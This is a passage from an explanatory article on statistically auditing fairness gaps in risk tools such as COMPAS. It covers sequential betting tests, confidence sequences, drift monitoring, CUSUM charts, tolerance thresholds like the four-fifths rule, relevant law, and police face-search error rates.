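| 5 | Black defendant only | 1.69 | −0.19 | 0.61 |

After pair 5 the adaptive stake is 0.15. The early swings cost the sceptic money, but they cannot cause extra false alarms, because the guarantee holds for any stake chosen before its pair arrives.

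The paper proves that this strategy eventually detects any constant gap. The expected number of pairs needed is at most of the order of (1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)), where Δ is the true gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs, as with fixed-sample tests. The constants in the proof are loose. If COMPAS's flags followed their averages exactly, the proven minimum for the sceptic's wealth would reach 20 only after about 510 pairs.

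If the auditor runs out of money or data before the wealth reaches 1/α, Chugg and colleagues allow the auditor to draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and reject if the wealth is at least U/α. An auditor whose final wealth was 8 would then have a 40% chance of rejecting at the 5% level. This step keeps the error guarantee and increases power, but the auditor can use it only once and must then stop testing for good. A court or a vendor might also object to a verdict that depends partly on a random draw.

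### Cases that do not arrive in pairs

Real cases do not arrive in pairs, so Chugg and colleagues let the sceptic wait until both groups have a new case. If several have piled up in one group, she bets with their average. Suppose three Black defendants' cases close first, two of them flagged, and then the case of an unflagged white defendant closes. The difference is 2/3 − 0, so with a stake of 0.5 her wealth grows by a third. The number of bets depends mainly on the smaller group, so a small group still means a long wait.

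Cases must also enter the game when their follow-up window closes, even if the outcome was known earlier. Otherwise the sceptic could make money even when the tool has no gap, as in the earlier example where one group's flagged re-offenders re-offended sooner. Ville's inequality limits false alarms from repeated checks, but not from pairs that misrepresent the two groups.

The auditor can use a sample that over-represents some people, provided the sampling probabilities are known. She then weights each flag by the person's share of the population divided by their share of the sample. In one of the paper's experiments, 5% of the sample came from the American northeast. If a quarter of the population lived there, each person sampled from there would count as five. A single pair could then move the difference by up to five, so the sceptic must scale her bets down to a tenth to be sure she never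 goes into debt, and her wealth grows more slowly.

### Allowing a small gap

With enough data, the test above will detect a gap of half a percentage point, which few people would call unfair. To test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance ε, the sceptic splits her money between two games with these multipliers:

1 + λ × (Ŷ of group 0 − Ŷ of group 1 − ε)

1 + λ × (Ŷ of group 1 − Ŷ of group 0 − ε)

The first game makes money only if group 0's rate is higher by more than ε, and the second only if group 1's is. The auditor treats each game as starting with 1 unit of money and rejects if either reaches 2/α. Each game then has a false alarm probability of at most α/2, so the probability of a false alarm in either game is at most α.

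The stakes in these games must not be negative. The paper's range includes negative stakes, but a negative stake in the first game is a bet that the difference is *below* ε, and a sceptic who could make that bet would get rich on a perfectly fair system.

For COMPAS's FPRs and a tolerance of 0.1, the best stake is about 0.25. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by an average of 0.0147 per pair, and the wealth reaches 40 after about 250 pairs, or two and a half months of settled cases. The smoothed monitor described earlier would reach the same tolerance after about 88 cases per group, but nobody has shown how often it raises false alarms. The number of pairs the betting test needs grows roughly with 1/(Δ − ε)², so the test takes longer when the gap Δ is closer to the tolerance ε.

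### More groups, and both error rates

Chugg and colleagues point out that J games are enough to test whether the rates are equal across J + 1 groups. We put the groups in any order and compare each with the next, because if all neighbours are equal then all groups are. The sceptic rejects when any game reaches J/α. For Broward County's six racial categories, that means five games and a target of 100, whereas comparing every pair would take fifteen games and a target of 300.

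The shortcut can be slow, however. If four groups have FPRs of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% and we compare them in that order, each game tests a gap of only 10 points, although the largest gap is 30. The shortcut also fails once we allow a tolerance, since several acceptable gaps between neighbours can add up to an unacceptable one. The auditor then needs all fifteen comparisons in both directions, which makes thirty games with a target of 600.

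Equalized odds requires one test among people with Y = 0 and another among people with Y = 1. The Bonferroni correction splits the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm equally between the two tests, so each has a limit of 2.5% and its target rises from 20 to 40. With a stake of 0.5, COMPAS's FPR game reaches 40 after about 74 pairs, compared with 60 pairs for a target of 20. The TPR game needs about 97 pairs of re-offenders.

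An auditor can also split α unequally. In pretrial detention the FPR usually matters more, so an auditor might give it 4% and the TPR 1%. The targets are then 25 and 100, and the games take about 65 and 121 pairs. Splitting α adds few pairs because the number of pairs depends on the logarithm of the target. With a tolerance, each error rate needs two games, and an equal split gives all four a target of 80.

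The auditor has to choose how to split α between the gaps before the data arrive, because moving more of it to whichever gap looks larger would bring back the problem of repeated looks.

### How the betting test did in experiments

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. In one version, they ran the permutation test after every batch of k cases with no correction for repeated testing, as a careless auditor might. In the other, they used a level of α/2 for the first batch, α/4 for the second, α/8 for the third and so on, which limits the overall probability of a false alarm to α.

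One model predicted loan defaults and had a gap of 3.4 points between people with and without a university education. The other predicted public health insurance and had a gap of 9 points between people with and without eyesight problems. (The main text gives the second gap as 1.1, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The appendix has the correct figure, 0.09.) To create a fair version of each model, the researchers added the gap to the predictions for the group with the lower average. They ran each test 300 times on each version, for values of α from 1% to 10%.

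Betting kept its false alarm rate within α throughout, and at a given false alarm rate it almost always detected the unfair model first. The uncorrected permutation test was faster in a few cases, but only with a false alarm rate far above α. The corrected version was slow, as expected, because the tenth batch of a 5% test has to reach significance at the 0.005% level.

A third experiment used synthetic insurance data, in which the average predicted risk was 23.5% for men and 17.4% for women. The betting method used the regional samples described above. It took longer than it did with a representative sample, but still beat the permutation tests, which had the advantage of representative data.

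These comparisons show that betting is better than misusing a fixed-sample test, but not that it is the best sequential test, because the paper deliberately leaves out other sequential methods. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) offers competing tests for yes-or-no flags. It builds them from *E-variables*, which are payoffs whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, like the sceptic's multiplier. With a suitable prior over the two rates, these tests were competitive with classical tests that do not allow early stopping.

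### Confidence sequences

A betting test shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is. To estimate its size, we need a *confidence sequence*, which is a series of intervals, one after each case, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true gap. With ordinary 95% intervals, the 95% chance applies only to each interval separately.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to run a separate betting game against every possible value of the gap. At each point, the interval contains the values against which the sceptic's money has not yet reached 1/α times the starting stake. With α = 0.05, the sceptic betting against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that threshold, so the true value stays in the interval forever with at least 95% probability. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner, 2022) provides such intervals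 for the difference between two rates, their ratio and their odds ratio.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula that needs no games. For the average difference between flags over t pairs, the margin of error is

1.7 × √{[log log(2t) + 0.72 × log(10.4/α)] / t}

They recommend this formula only where simplicity is vital, and otherwise prefer *mixture* boundaries, which average over many possible stakes. A mixture boundary can be tuned to be narrowest around a chosen number of cases. The table compares both methods with an ordinary interval for COMPAS's FPR gap. The mixture column uses a normal mixture tuned for 1,488 pairs, the number of white defendants without a new arrest in ProPublica's file. It estimates the variance from the data, which is a large-sample approximation.

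| Pairs | Ordinary interval, one look | Mixture boundary | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±12.8 points | ±28.0 | ±39.9 |
| 400 | ±6.4 | ±10.6 | ±20.4 |
| 1,488 | ±3.3 | ±5.1 | ±10.7 |
| 10,000 | ±1.3 | ±2.1 | ±4.2 |

At 1,488 pairs, the mixture interval is about 55% wider than the ordinary one. Howard and colleagues found that a similar boundary stayed within twice the ordinary width over a 100,000-fold range in the number of cases. The simple formula gives a much wider interval here, partly because it assumes the largest possible variance for the difference between two flags.

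No method can eliminate the extra width. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that every confidence sequence has a total error probability of α, which is spread over all sample sizes. A sequence that is narrower later must therefore be wider early on. An auditor who mainly wants an answer in the first few months should tune the boundary for a few hundred cases and accept slightly wider intervals later.

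A confidence sequence can also provide evidence that the gap is within a tolerance ε, if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε. The sceptic's failure to get rich doesn't show this, because there may just be too little data. If the true gap is zero, getting an interval that narrow with the mixture boundary above would take roughly 450 pairs for a tolerance of ten percentage points, and about 1,550 for five.

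### Monitors with error bounds

The monitors of Henzinger and colleagues, mentioned earlier, attach an error bound to each estimate and can offer either kind of guarantee. A *pointwise sound* monitor gives an interval that is correct with 95% probability at each moment. A *uniformly sound* monitor has a 95% chance of never giving a wrong interval. Henzinger and colleagues prove by example that the first kind is not enough for continuous monitoring. For a fair coin, a standard pointwise interval has at least a 95% chance of being right at any given toss, but it is certain to be wrong at some toss if the tossing continues forever.

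For systems whose states the monitor can fully observe, the pointwise margin for a difference between two rates after t pairs is

√[(2/t) × log(2/α)]

The uniform margin instead uses a formula based on work by Howard and colleagues. After 1,488 pairs, the pointwise margin is 7.0 points and the uniform margin is 15.6. A county that intends to act the first time the interval excludes zero needs the uniform margin.

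These monitors also combine cases in pairs, but they do not average the unmatched ones. Storing every unmatched case could take unlimited memory, so the monitor keeps only counts and later draws the unmatched cases in random order. This is valid because the order of independent cases carries no information about the rate.

The margins become much wider when the monitor cannot observe the system's full state. It then needs an upper limit on the *mixing time*, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the system's behavior. In a simulated lending system with 171 hidden states, a cautious limit was about 170,000 steps. After some 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly settled, but the guaranteed interval still covered everything from −1 to 1. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 for the difference in approval rates between the groups would have taken about a trillion observations.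 A tighter limit helped greatly in a smaller example, but an outside auditor may have no way to obtain one.

In a fully observed lending simulation, the monitor tracked equal opportunity with intervals centred on the true value, and each update took about 22 microseconds. All of these experiments used pointwise monitors, so they do not show how quickly a uniformly sound monitor would detect an unfair lender. By the paper's estimate, making a monitor uniformly sound widens its intervals by a factor that grows like √(log log t) at best and √(log t) with cruder methods.

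### An audit that often ends undecided

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studies an auditor who chooses when to query a model about the next person, pays for each query, and wants to decide with as few queries as possible whether the gap exceeds 0.05. After each answer, the auditor finds the pair of rates that best fits the data with a gap above 0.05 and the pair that best fits with a gap of at most 0.05. The test statistic is the logarithm of the first pair's likelihood divided by the second's. The auditor reports a violation if the statistic rises to 2.77 and compliance if it falls to −1.56, and otherwise continues until reaching 4,000 queries or the end of the available data.

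The models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the groups are men and women. One set of data is a Californian census sample and the other is Adult, an older census dataset that fairness researchers often use. Each row below summarizes 20 runs:

| Data and rate compared | True gap | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Undecided | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, flag rate | 17.2 points | 100% | 0% | 0% | 191 |
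| California, flag rate | 9.2 points | 75% | 0% | 25% | 2,349 |
| California, TPR | 0.9 points | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1,257 |
| California, TPR | 2.0 points | 70% | 0% | 30% | 2,711 |
| Adult, TPR | 7.5 points | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2,751 |
| Adult, TPR | 8.2 points | 30% | 0% | 70% | 2,492 |

The audit was quick when the gap was far above the tolerance. For the two Adult models with TPR gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, it usually ended without a verdict, even though both gaps exceed the tolerance by about 50% or more.

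Giving the auditor the raw score behind each prediction cut the average number of queries in the flag-rate audit of the first Californian model from 2,349 to 708, but most TPR audits on Adult still ended undecided. The audits that use scores also test the gap in average scores rather than the gap in flags, and the two can differ.

The stopping limits also have no exact guarantee. They come from Abraham Wald's sequential test, which compares two hypotheses that each give exact rates. Here each hypothesis covers many possible rates, and the auditor picks the best-fitting ones after seeing the data. This is like letting the sceptic choose her stake after the flags are known, so Ville's inequality does not apply. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore call the limits "operational" and report how often the audit was wrong. The audit wrongly reported a violation in two of 20 runs for one compliant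 model, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether the real rate is above 5%.

The researchers also compare their audit with a fixed-sample test, which was right in all 20 runs for both Adult models. That test could hardly be wrong, because it used all 3,362 people with Y = 1 in the Adult pool, and the researchers had computed the "true" gap from the same people. The comparison is therefore less damaging to the audit than it looks.

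For a verdict about future people, "undecided" is the better answer. If the pool were split equally between men and women and the TPRs were near 60%, the standard error of the gap would be 1.7 points. A measured gap of 7.5 points would be one and a half standard errors above the tolerance, which is not enough to be significant in an ordinary two-sided 5% test, even if the data were checked only once.

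## What if the system or the people it screens change?

The confidence sequences and betting tests above weight all cases equally. This helps as long as both groups' rates stay the same. But if the vendor revises the score in year nine, the first eight years of records come from the old version.

### The average gap, the gap now, and the change

A monitor can report the average gap since it started, the gap now, or whether the gap has changed. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness: A Runtime Perspective*, distinguish the first two by treating each case as the toss of a coin whose chance of heads can differ from toss to toss. For the FPR, heads is a flag on someone with Y = 0, and each group has its own sequence of coins. The monitor can compute the share of heads so far by counting, but it has to estimate the chance of heads on the latest coin because that chance is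 hidden.

Three invented systems show how far the answers can diverge:

| History, in cases per group | Average gap | Gap now | Recent change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-point gap for 10,500 cases | 20 points | 20 points | No |
| No gap for 10,000 cases, then 20 points for 500 | 1 point | 20 points | Yes |
| 20-point gap for 10,000 cases, then none for 500 | 19 points | 0 | Yes |

A monitor that detects only changes would miss the first system's gap. A monitor that tracks the average gap would fail to flag the second system and would keep flagging the third after its owner had fixed it. The average is still the right measure of how a system has treated people so far, but a county deciding whether to keep using a tool needs to know the current gap.

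The average reacts slowly because, as Cano and colleagues prove, the t-th case can move a rate by at most 1/t. If a gap of g opens after n cases with no gap, the average gap after m more cases is g × m / (n + m). With n = 10,000 and g = 0.2, the average reaches 0.1 only after another 10,000 cases per group. At Broward County's pace of about a hundred white defendants a month with no new arrest, that would take more than eight years, plus the two-year follow-up window.

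### Windows and forgetting

The simplest remedy is to compute each rate from only the last w cases in the group. If a gap of g appears, the measured gap averages g × m / w once m of those cases are new. With a window of 500, a new gap of 0.2 is measured as 0.1 on average after 250 cases, which takes two and a half months in Broward County.

The price is noise. The formula for the standard error of a gap still applies, but both groups' counts are now fixed at w, so the error no longer shrinks as records accumulate. If both FPRs are 30%, it is 2.9 points for a window of 500, compared with 0.6 points for 10,000 cases. The table shows what that means for a tolerance of ten points. The last column is a normal approximation for a monitor that looks after every case:

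| Window, cases per group | Standard error | Cases until a new 20-point gap reads as 10 | Chance of a false alarm within 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 points | 50 | almost certain |
| 250 | 4.1 points | 125 | 97% |
| 500 | 2.9 points | 250 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 500 | 0.02% |

A window of 500 is a reasonable compromise, but only for groups with plenty of cases. If a group has five cases a month, its last 500 go back more than eight years. Limiting the window to the past year would leave 60 cases and a standard error of at least six points.

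*Exponential forgetting* lets old cases fade instead of dropping them all at once. After each case the monitor updates the group's rate as follows:

new rate = (1 − a) × old rate + a × flag

With a = 0.004, a flag raises a rate of 30% to 30.28%, and a case without a flag lowers it to 29.88%. Each case loses 0.4% of its weight whenever another arrives. The monitor needs to store only one number per group, and the estimate is as noisy as one computed from a window of (2 − a)/a cases, which is 499 here.

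At the same noise level, forgetting responds to a change sooner than the window but takes longer to reflect it fully. When a gap of 20 points appears, the estimate with forgetting reaches 10 points after 173 cases and 18 after about 575, while the window's estimate takes 250 and 450. Forgetting is slower to reach 18 because old cases never lose all their weight. Cano and colleagues suggest this kind of discounting as future work, since it covers the range between the average over all cases and the rate for the latest one.

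### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, looks for lasting change by adding up small excesses until luck is no longer a likely explanation. The auditor chooses a reference value k and an alarm limit h. The sum S starts at zero, and each new observation x updates it:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds h. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, x is the gap in each period, k is 0.11 (a tolerance of 0.1 plus a slack of 0.01) and h is 0.1. Here are six invented quarters with those settings:

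| Quarter | Gap | Gap − 0.11 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.15 | +0.04 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.16 | +0.05 | 0.12, alarm |

The gap exceeds the tolerance in quarter 2, but the next quarter cancels the excess. Three bad quarters in a row set off the alarm. In the paper, the researchers tested this method on demographic parity, using 30 simulated observations with a built-in drift, so their results do not show that the settings suit real data.

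To detect a change from an earlier gap, rather than an excess over the tolerance, the auditor can set k halfway between the old gap and the new gap that matters. Suppose we compare defendants in pairs, as in the betting test, so that x is 1, 0 or −1. Both FPRs are 30% at first and then become 40% and 20%, so k is 0.1. A standard approximation gives these averages:

| Alarm limit h | Pairs until the first false alarm | Pairs to detect the new gap |
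|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 40 |
| 10 | 3,400 | 90 |
| 15 | 38,000 | 140 |
| 18 | 160,000 | 170 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 10, or from 10 to 15, adds about 50 pairs to the delay and makes false alarms less than a tenth as frequent. Each chart detects a gap in only one direction, so the auditor needs a second chart for the other direction. Adding it halves the time to the first false alarm. Two charts with a limit of 18 raise about as few false alarms as a window of 500 and detect the new gap slightly sooner. But they would usually miss a lasting gap of five points, because it is below k, so the sum keeps falling back to zero.

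These averages assume we know the rates before the change. Roy and colleagues ran CUSUM charts on equalized-odds gaps in their simulated patients, and found that the errors depended much more on which random cohort they had drawn than on the disease. At their reference limit, seven of the eight missed shifts came from cohorts that produced none of the 27 false alarms. A limit tuned on one hospital's patients may therefore fail at another, even if both use the same model for the same disease.

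### What a betting test proves when rates move

Chugg and colleagues show that their test keeps its guarantee against false alarms when rates change, but it then tests the claim that the gap is zero at every moment. Rejecting that claim indicates that there was a gap at some point, though it may have closed years ago. The test can also miss a gap that opens and closes again, since the proof guarantees detection only if the gap eventually stays above some minimum.

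A long fair period also slows the test down. Suppose both FPRs are 30% for 10,000 pairs and then become 40% and 20%. A sceptic who used the best single stake for the whole record would need about 830 pairs after the change to reach 20, compared with about 63 if the gap had existed from the start. Her best stake is only 0.04, because any large stake would have ruined her during the fair period.

The paper's bound does not rule out such a delay. If a gap opens after n fair pairs, the bound on the expected number of pairs is the earlier limit plus n, all multiplied by an unspecified constant. After 10,000 fair pairs, it therefore allows thousands more. In the paper's experiment, an unfair model replaced a fair one after only 400 steps. Betting still beat the corrected permutation tests, which sometimes exceeded their permitted rate of false alarms because shuffling is valid only if the data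 do not change over time.

The sceptic can open a new game each year with part of her starting money. She puts in 1/2 in the first year, 1/6 in the second, and 1/[j(j + 1)] in year j. These shares never add up to more than 1, so the chance that any game ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%. In year nine her share is 1/90, which she must multiply by 1,800 to reach 20. With the best stake, that takes about 160 pairs if the gap appears when the game opens.

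### Changes that follow a rule

Cano and colleagues prove that no monitor can determine a rate's long-run average from a finite record if the rate can change in any way at all. The earlier university example is similar because the university could still balance its admissions.

A wrong assumption about how a system changes can be worse than no assumption. In one example, a system uses a coin with a 90% chance of heads for a long time, then one with a 10% chance for equally long, and keeps alternating. The long-run average is 50%, but a monitor that assumes one constant coin will report a bias with high confidence long before the first switch.

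An auditor who knows how the rate changes can still estimate it. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) covers systems in which each outcome shifts the next rate by a known amount. The monitor subtracts the accumulated shift from each outcome, averages the results to estimate the starting rate, and adds the current accumulated shift to get the present rate. This could work if a lender's written policy fixed the shifts, but an outside auditor of COMPAS would have no way to know them.

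### Different people, same tool

Error rates can change while the tool stays the same. In the earlier example, a group has 50 people at 20% risk and 50 at 60% risk, and the tool flags only those at 60%, so the FPR is 33% (20 of 60). If the police stop arresting people for minor offences, half of the low-risk people may no longer appear in court. The group would then have 40 people with Y = 0, 20 of them flagged, and the FPR would be 50%, even though no one's risk or score had changed.

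Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed a tool in actual use. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients for their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The researchers counted the riskiest tenth as flagged:

| Scores from | Share with the outcome | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
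| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 8.5% | 18.3% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 8.7% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 8.8% | 14.3% |

The error rates hardly changed, although the higher FPR meant about 18,000 more wrong flags a year. Since a tenth of patients are always flagged, a fall in the number of people with the outcome raises the FPR unless the TPR rises enough to offset it. The PPV fell by four points, more than three of which are due to the lower base rate alone. Monitoring predictive values would therefore have shown the pandemic's effect much more clearly than monitoring error rates. But these figures combine all patients, so they do not show whether any gap between groups changed.

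Gaps between groups can stay stable even when accuracy declines. *Retiring Adult* (2021) took income-prediction models trained on 2014 American census data and tested them on data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell, but the equal-opportunity gaps stayed essentially constant.

### When the developer updates the model

The most detailed record of gaps over time comes from Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They trained models on veterans' surgeries from 2013 to predict three complications within 30 days, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on about 1.6 million operations. The models copy the design of a widely used surgical risk calculator but were not themselves in clinical use. These were the gaps at the start, as women's rates minus men's, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

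| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap | 8.6 (−22.5 to 21.5) | −13.8 (−22.2 to −7.3) | −17.9 (−34.4 to −1.4) |
| FPR gap | −12.5 (−13.8 to −11.2) | −11.4 (−13.1 to −9.7) | −9.3 (−10.5 to −8.1) |

Over the ten years, the FPR gap between the sexes widened in all three models. In the pneumonia model, the FPR also rose faster for Black patients than for white patients. It had started 1.2 points lower for Black patients, so the gap must have shrunk to zero before it grew in the other direction. The first part of that drift would have looked like an improvement on a monitor that recorded only the size of the gap.

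Davis and colleagues also ran a second version of each model that recalibrated itself when its predictions became less accurate. They timed the updates with *adaptive windowing*, which compares older and newer cases and discards the older ones when the two differ. This method triggered two updates for the death model, six for readmission and four for pneumonia. The updates brought the sex gap in FPR for readmission back to about its original size, slowed its growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. They did not close the racial gap for pneumonia either. The method checked calibration only across the whole population, which was 91% male, so the updates would not necessarily improve predictions for women.

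An auditor who knows the date of an update can start new counters for each version, which is simpler than detecting the change and keeps the versions apart. The new counters stay empty until the first follow-up windows close. If the old records contain the features the new version needs, the auditor can avoid that wait by applying it to people whose outcomes are already known.

American federal prisons use a risk assessment tool called PATTERN, which the government must by law re-examine every year. For the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), consultants calculated scores for 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year, using a version that the prisons adopted only in 2022. That version still overpredicted general re-offending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, as earlier versions had.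 This is a failure of calibration, and the review does not treat it as a gap in error rates. Rescoring shows only how the new version would have treated past prisoners, who may differ from future ones.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider an owner who wants to change the model during an audit, which can take months. The owner tells the auditor which models might replace it, and the auditor looks for those with the same gap as the current one. A weak audit finds one such model, and a strong audit finds them all. Ajarra and Basu prove that both are possible with a limited number of samples if there are finitely many candidates.

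Their fairness results concern demographic parity, which can be measured without knowing people's outcomes. An auditor of equalized odds would need samples of people whose outcomes are known. An update that preserves the gap between groups is reassuring only if the gap was already acceptable.

### When decisions change people

A system's decisions can also change the people it later screens. *FairSense* (2025) describes a bank that approves extra loans for a group with lower credit scores to satisfy demographic parity at launch. If members of that group default more often, their scores fall faster than other people's, and the initially fair system can become unfair even though the model hasn't changed.

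Feedback can also make a harmful system look better. Suppose a tool flags 60 of 100 people who would re-offend anyway and 30 of 100 who would not. Everyone flagged goes to jail for a few weeks. Of the 30 who would not have re-offended, 10 lose their jobs and re-offend because of it. These 10 appear in the records as correct flags, so the FPR falls from 30% to 22% (20 of 90) and the TPR rises from 60% to 64% (70 of 110). If this happens mainly in the group with the higher FPR, the FPR gap shrinks because the tool has harmed that group.

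Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, find the same danger in a model of lending where repaying a loan raises a person's score and defaulting lowers it. If the lender judges its results only by its prediction errors, they can improve because applicants have become less creditworthy and refusing them is more often correct.

Their main result is that a fairer policy that at first costs the lender more than a less fair one can end up both cheaper for the lender and fairer to applicants, once each policy has changed the population it serves. If the fairer policy never accepts a smaller share of either group, the condition is that lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them would. If the policy is fairer partly because it accepts fewer advantaged applicants, the lender's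 gains on one group must also exceed its losses on the other.

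## How large a gap counts as unfair?

Judging whether a measured gap is unfair takes two separate decisions. The first is how large a gap matters, which depends on the harm that errors do. The second is how sure the auditor must be that the gap is that large, which depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict. The usual significance test merges the two, because it only checks whether the data rule out a gap of exactly zero.

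### Testing for a gap of zero

Here are two invented tools:

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| FPRs | 31% and 30% | 50% and 30% |
| People with Y = 0 in each group | 100,000 | 20 |
| Gap | 1 point | 20 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.6 to 1.4 | −10 to 50 |
| Test for zero | significant | not significant |

A significance test can fail a tool with a trivial gap and pass one that may be wrongly flagging half of a group. With enough data, nearly every tool fails. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the American government, similarly observes that virtually every hiring practice has some adverse effect on some protected group.

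Testing against a tolerance ε instead of zero can spare the first tool, but somebody has to choose ε.

### Where 0.1 and 0.05 come from

Most researchers set the limit at 0.1 or 0.05. Baumeister and colleagues used 0.1 for COMPAS, as did the CUSUM chart in the last section. Cherian and Candès looked for groups more than five points above the average. The online demonstration of the AIF360 toolkit labels differences between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair, while Fairlearn's training methods have a default target of 0.01. None of these round numbers comes from a calculation of harm. Pitsiorlas and colleagues call their limit of 0.05 a "regulatory tolerance", although no regulator set it.

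The best-known limit on a ratio, four-fifths, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four American federal agencies adopted these guidelines in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024).

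A ratio limit allows a different gap at each level:

| Highest selection rate | Lowest rate that passes | Gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 18 points |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2 points |

So a tolerance of 0.1 agrees with the four-fifths rule only when the higher rate is 50%.

The rule also concerns selection rates, the share of all applicants who get the job. It doesn't account for whether the rejected applicants could have done the work, so it tests for demographic parity with some slack. Using it for TPRs is a fair analogy if a flag is a benefit, because the TPR is the selection rate among people who deserve to be selected. For FPRs, it is unclear which rates to divide. Among COMPAS defendants who did not reoffend, the ratio between groups is 0.52 for the share wrongly flagged and 0.72 for the share correctly left unflagged. Both ratios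 fail the rule, but at low error rates one can pass while the other fails.

The Guidelines qualify their threshold more carefully than many papers that borrow it. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, in which case agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure used elsewhere. For example, if an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.6, but this is weak evidence of adverse impact because the numbers are so small.

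### What the law requires

The four-fifths rule was a guide for enforcement agencies, never a legal definition of discrimination. By the end of 2026 it had lost most of its official support.

The law behind it concerns *disparate impact*, where a practice puts one group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. According to Paretti, a lawyer at Littler Mendelson, the EEOC then planned to close almost all charges based only on disparate impact by the end of that September. The people who filed them could still sue on their own.

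In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines violate both the Constitution and Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. It sees disparate-impact liability as a way to uncover practices that are probably intentional discrimination, and it objects that the Guidelines burden employers with elaborate studies to justify their tests. It still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intent. The government's personnel office removed the Guidelines from its hiring rules effective July 31, as NT Lakis reports. The EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them in December, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* gives the vote as 2 to 1, on December 8.

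Title VII itself has not changed. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the June opinion did not end private claims or claims under state law. An employer whose test rejects far more women than men can still lose in court, but the statute gives no figure for how large the difference must be.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The auditor compares sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate in that comparison. The employer must publish the results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although the figure might help someone sue under another law. The audit need not report error rates, which would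 be hard to find because employers rarely learn how rejected candidates would have performed.

The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating error rates. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. A provider could meet this last requirement by publishing TPRs and FPRs by group, but the Act does not limit how far they may differ. Britain's Public Sector Equality Duty, which covers the police, requires public bodies to consider equality but sets no numerical limit either.

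None of these laws sets a maximum allowed gap in TPR or FPR, so an operator would be wrong to describe a ten-point gap as "within the legal limit."

### Police face search

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software for these searches, using images of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 photographs. The software gives each possible match a similarity score. A flag means that a search returns at least one match above the cut-off, so a false positive is a match for someone who isn't in the database. At a cut-off of 0.8, the rates were:

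| Person in the searched image | FPR | Standard error | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.04 | 98.7% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 1.1 | 99.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 1.5 | 99.2% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0 | 98.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.1 | 98.6% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.3 | 98.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 2.6 | 99.4% |

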